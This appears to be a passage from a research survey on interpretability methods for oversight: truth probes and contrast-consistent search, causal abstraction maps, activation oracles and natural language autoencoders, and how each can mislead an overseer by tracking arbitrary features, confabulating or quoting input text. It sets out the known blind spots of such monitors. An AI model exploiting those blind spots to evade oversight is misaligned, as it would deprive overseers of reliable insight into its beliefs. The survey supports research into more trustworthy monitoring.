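One good probe is enough to show that an overseer is missing something. Suppose the overseer A repeats UnifiedQA's answers. Whenever the probe and the model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Since the probe is right on 12.9 percentage points more of the questions, it must be right in more than half of these disagreements. (If their errors were independent, it would be right in about 68% of them.) An observer who knew both accuracy figures and learned of a disagreement would side with the probe, so A does not dominate the network.

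The example assumes we know which end of the probe's scale means "true". The formula does not determine this, because reversing a perfectly consistent probe leaves its score unchanged, much as reversing both a planner and a reward function leaves behaviour unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on each test, though they also suggested a way to find the right one without knowing the correct answers.

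### Arbitrary features that pass for knowledge

The weak point is the claim that few other features behave like truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly. For example, a probe could track whether a question has an even number of letters, outputting *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the number is even and the reverse when it is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and the smaller is always 0, so both terms of the formula are 0.

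They also show that you can turn any imperfect probe into one that gives whatever answers you choose and has the same score, under a slightly corrected version of the formula. You do this by replacing each probability *p* with 1 − *p* on every question where the answer you want differs from the probe's.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, training each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. In one experiment, they asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance level (50%), and many probes trained by contrast-consistent search separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

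In a more natural version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and always giving wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted these wrong answers, though she had not yet given any opinion on the text in question. Changing the instructions in the prompt also changed the probes' accuracy, even when the questions stayed the same.

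Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probe in the first Alice experiment may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her statement matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking her opinion. They also found that contrast-consistent search agreed closely with a standard method that looks for the greatest variation in the activations and ignores consistency. This suggests that the consistency rule had little effect on the results.

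On Christiano's account, none of these tables is a serious obstacle to dominating C. Both the observer and A could read "Banana" from the prompt. A table of Alice's opinions is also a valid ascription, and A can match it by working out what she would say. But a researcher who finds only these tables might conclude that A dominates the network even though A knows nothing about the network's own view of the review. The experiments therefore show that it is risky to stop after finding one table, but they don't show that belief ascription is meaningless.

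Adding more rules of logic might not help to identify a model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps to predict what they write, and each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that even after contrast-consistent search removes the distracting difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

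### Truth probes and the standards for a belief

Probes trained with labels did well throughout those experiments, but they can fail when the wording changes. In 2023, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained on sentences without "not" failed on the negated versions, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth.

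*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that probes trained on simple factual statements can fail almost completely on negated ones. It scores a probe by how often the probe ranks a true statement above a false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On simple statements, the probes scored nearly 1 from the fourth layer of a network onwards. On negated statements, they scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that detected only whether the things named in a sentence belong together would behave this way, since it would rank "Paris is not in France" as highly as a true statement. In the middle layers, the probes handled both kinds of statement.

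In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling something inside a language model a belief:

- *Accuracy*: it should usually be right about matters on which one would expect the model to be right.
- *Coherence*: it should obey the rules of logic and probability.
- *Uniformity*: it should represent truth in the same way across different subjects.
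- *Use*: the model should rely on it in producing its output.

Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, because an accurate probe may fail on subjects for which nobody has labels, and many structures are coherent. Uniformity helps because a translation that works the same way everywhere can be applied to subjects where nobody knows the answers. It also excludes ascriptions that need a new translation for each case. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a matter of degree and expect real models to fall between complete uniformity and none.

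A definition that required all four standards would require less of A than Christiano's does, because the standard of use would exclude knowledge that a computation doesn't use, such as the model in Flint's vacuum cleaner.

Recent evidence on uniformity is mixed. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a single truth direction on statements about cities, Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both, then applied it unchanged to 15 models on 200 other statements. Its ranking scores ran from 0.94 to 1.00. Including negations in the training data seems to have avoided the reversal described above. But when the threshold passed only 1% of false statements, the direction typically recognised only half of the true ones. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites Ying and colleagues, who argue that truth has no single universal direction, and that some directions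 apply generally while others work only for particular subjects.

Even a probe that transfers well may not track belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to models playing characters from earlier times, and warns that the probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. The paper also reports a direction that separates falsehoods people of the period believed from other falsehoods. This direction is almost at right angles to the truth direction. Christiano would count a table based on either direction, just as he draws up separate tables for a bilingual system.

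Readings can also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment in which one language model's assertion shifted another's internal representation of whether a claim was true. A table of a model's beliefs may therefore be accurate only for one moment, and A would have to keep up with the changes.

### Maps that fit any network to any algorithm

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see how the network's output changes. *Causal abstraction* does this by comparing the network with a simple algorithm proposed as an explanation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how much such comparisons prove.

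One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm records whether the first or the second friend is doing the giving, and then names the other. The test has four steps:

1. A map translates the network's activations into new variables, and the researchers choose some of these to stand for the algorithm's record.
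2. They run the network on two sentences and replace the chosen variables from one with those from the other.
3. They translate the result back into activations and let the network finish.
4. They check whether it outputs the name that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, no layer loses information about the input, every layer can produce every output, the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and the network solves the task.

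In practice, flexible maps did well even when the network could not solve the task. On a task about whether pairs of numbers match, they succeeded over 80% of the time with a network whose weights were still random, compared with about 50% for guessing. On the sentence task, they were almost perfect with random language models of every size tested, and they also worked on two small trained models that had never learned the task. For one algorithm, every map stayed near 50%, which the researchers attribute to the maps still being too weak.

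Putnam's mapping of a rock failed Chalmers's requirements because it covered only the sequence of states the rock actually went through. Under the theorem's maps, a network also responds correctly to interventions, so *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as an even stronger argument of the same kind as Putnam's. Philosophers had presumed that causal requirements would rule out such trivial cases.

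Testing the map on new material offers some protection. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed. Linear maps also followed the network's real ability more closely, though they sometimes scored higher than the network. The researchers cannot justify preferring linear maps in general, and they cite evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. If only linear readings counted as reasonable, A could dominate a network without knowing whatever the network stored nonlinearly.

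When the task is easy, limiting the interpreter's computation might not rule out such maps, but A could then work out for itself who gave the mango to whom.

### Models that describe another model's activations

Researchers now train language models to describe activations in English, rather than testing one fact at a time. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked whether these descriptions reveal anything that the input text does not. When asked about facts such as a country's currency, a version of Llama 3 trained to read another copy's activations was right 64% of the time on average. An ordinary copy that saw only the text also scored 64%. With Ministral, the text alone did better, at 68% against 61%.

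Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and gave only this reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama 3. That copy got 82% of the currencies right, against 79% for the version that read the activations directly. It did somewhat worse at naming the sport an athlete plays (76% against 84%). So the describing model could have answered many of the questions by recovering the text and adding its own knowledge. When the researchers gave the describing model information that the model being described lacked, it often made up answers from that information.

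If an observer trusts such an answer, ascribing it to C does the same harm as ascribing the results of a primality test to the adding program.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on varied tasks to answer questions about activations, and report that these models match or beat earlier methods at auditing other models. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that the oracles can be vague or invent things, and may succeed by reconstructing the text. Their changes made the oracles much easier to use but only slightly more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. It cites research that found the same problem in a language model, whose written confidence carried almost no information about whether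 it was right, although a linear probe could predict this from the model's activations.

An oracle's failure to report something is also weak evidence that the activations don't represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An A that relied on such an oracle could fail to dominate a network because the oracle missed a fact that the activations represented.

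A newer design does not need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One writes an English description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The score is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the work, says that the descriptions become more informative during training.

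A description can help a model rebuild an activation without being true. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both models first train on summaries, written by Anthropic's model Claude, of the text that came before the activation. A description can get much of its score by quoting that text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a version that saw activations from 12 consecutive positions quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) on average, and its descriptions accounted for about 80% of the variation in the activations. A model that saw only the last 12 tokens, and no description, accounted for 64%. The paper found no sign in its other tests that this was yet a major problem.

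The most direct test is in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which used activations from 40 conversations. The true account of an activation scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that a different training method, which models the whole range of activations compatible with a description, limits the growth of invented claims.

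An overseer often needs to check one claim, such as whether a network expects anyone to verify its answer. A description with that claim reversed might reconstruct the activation almost as well as a true one, so the observer has little reason to adopt A's view of that claim just because the reconstruction is good.
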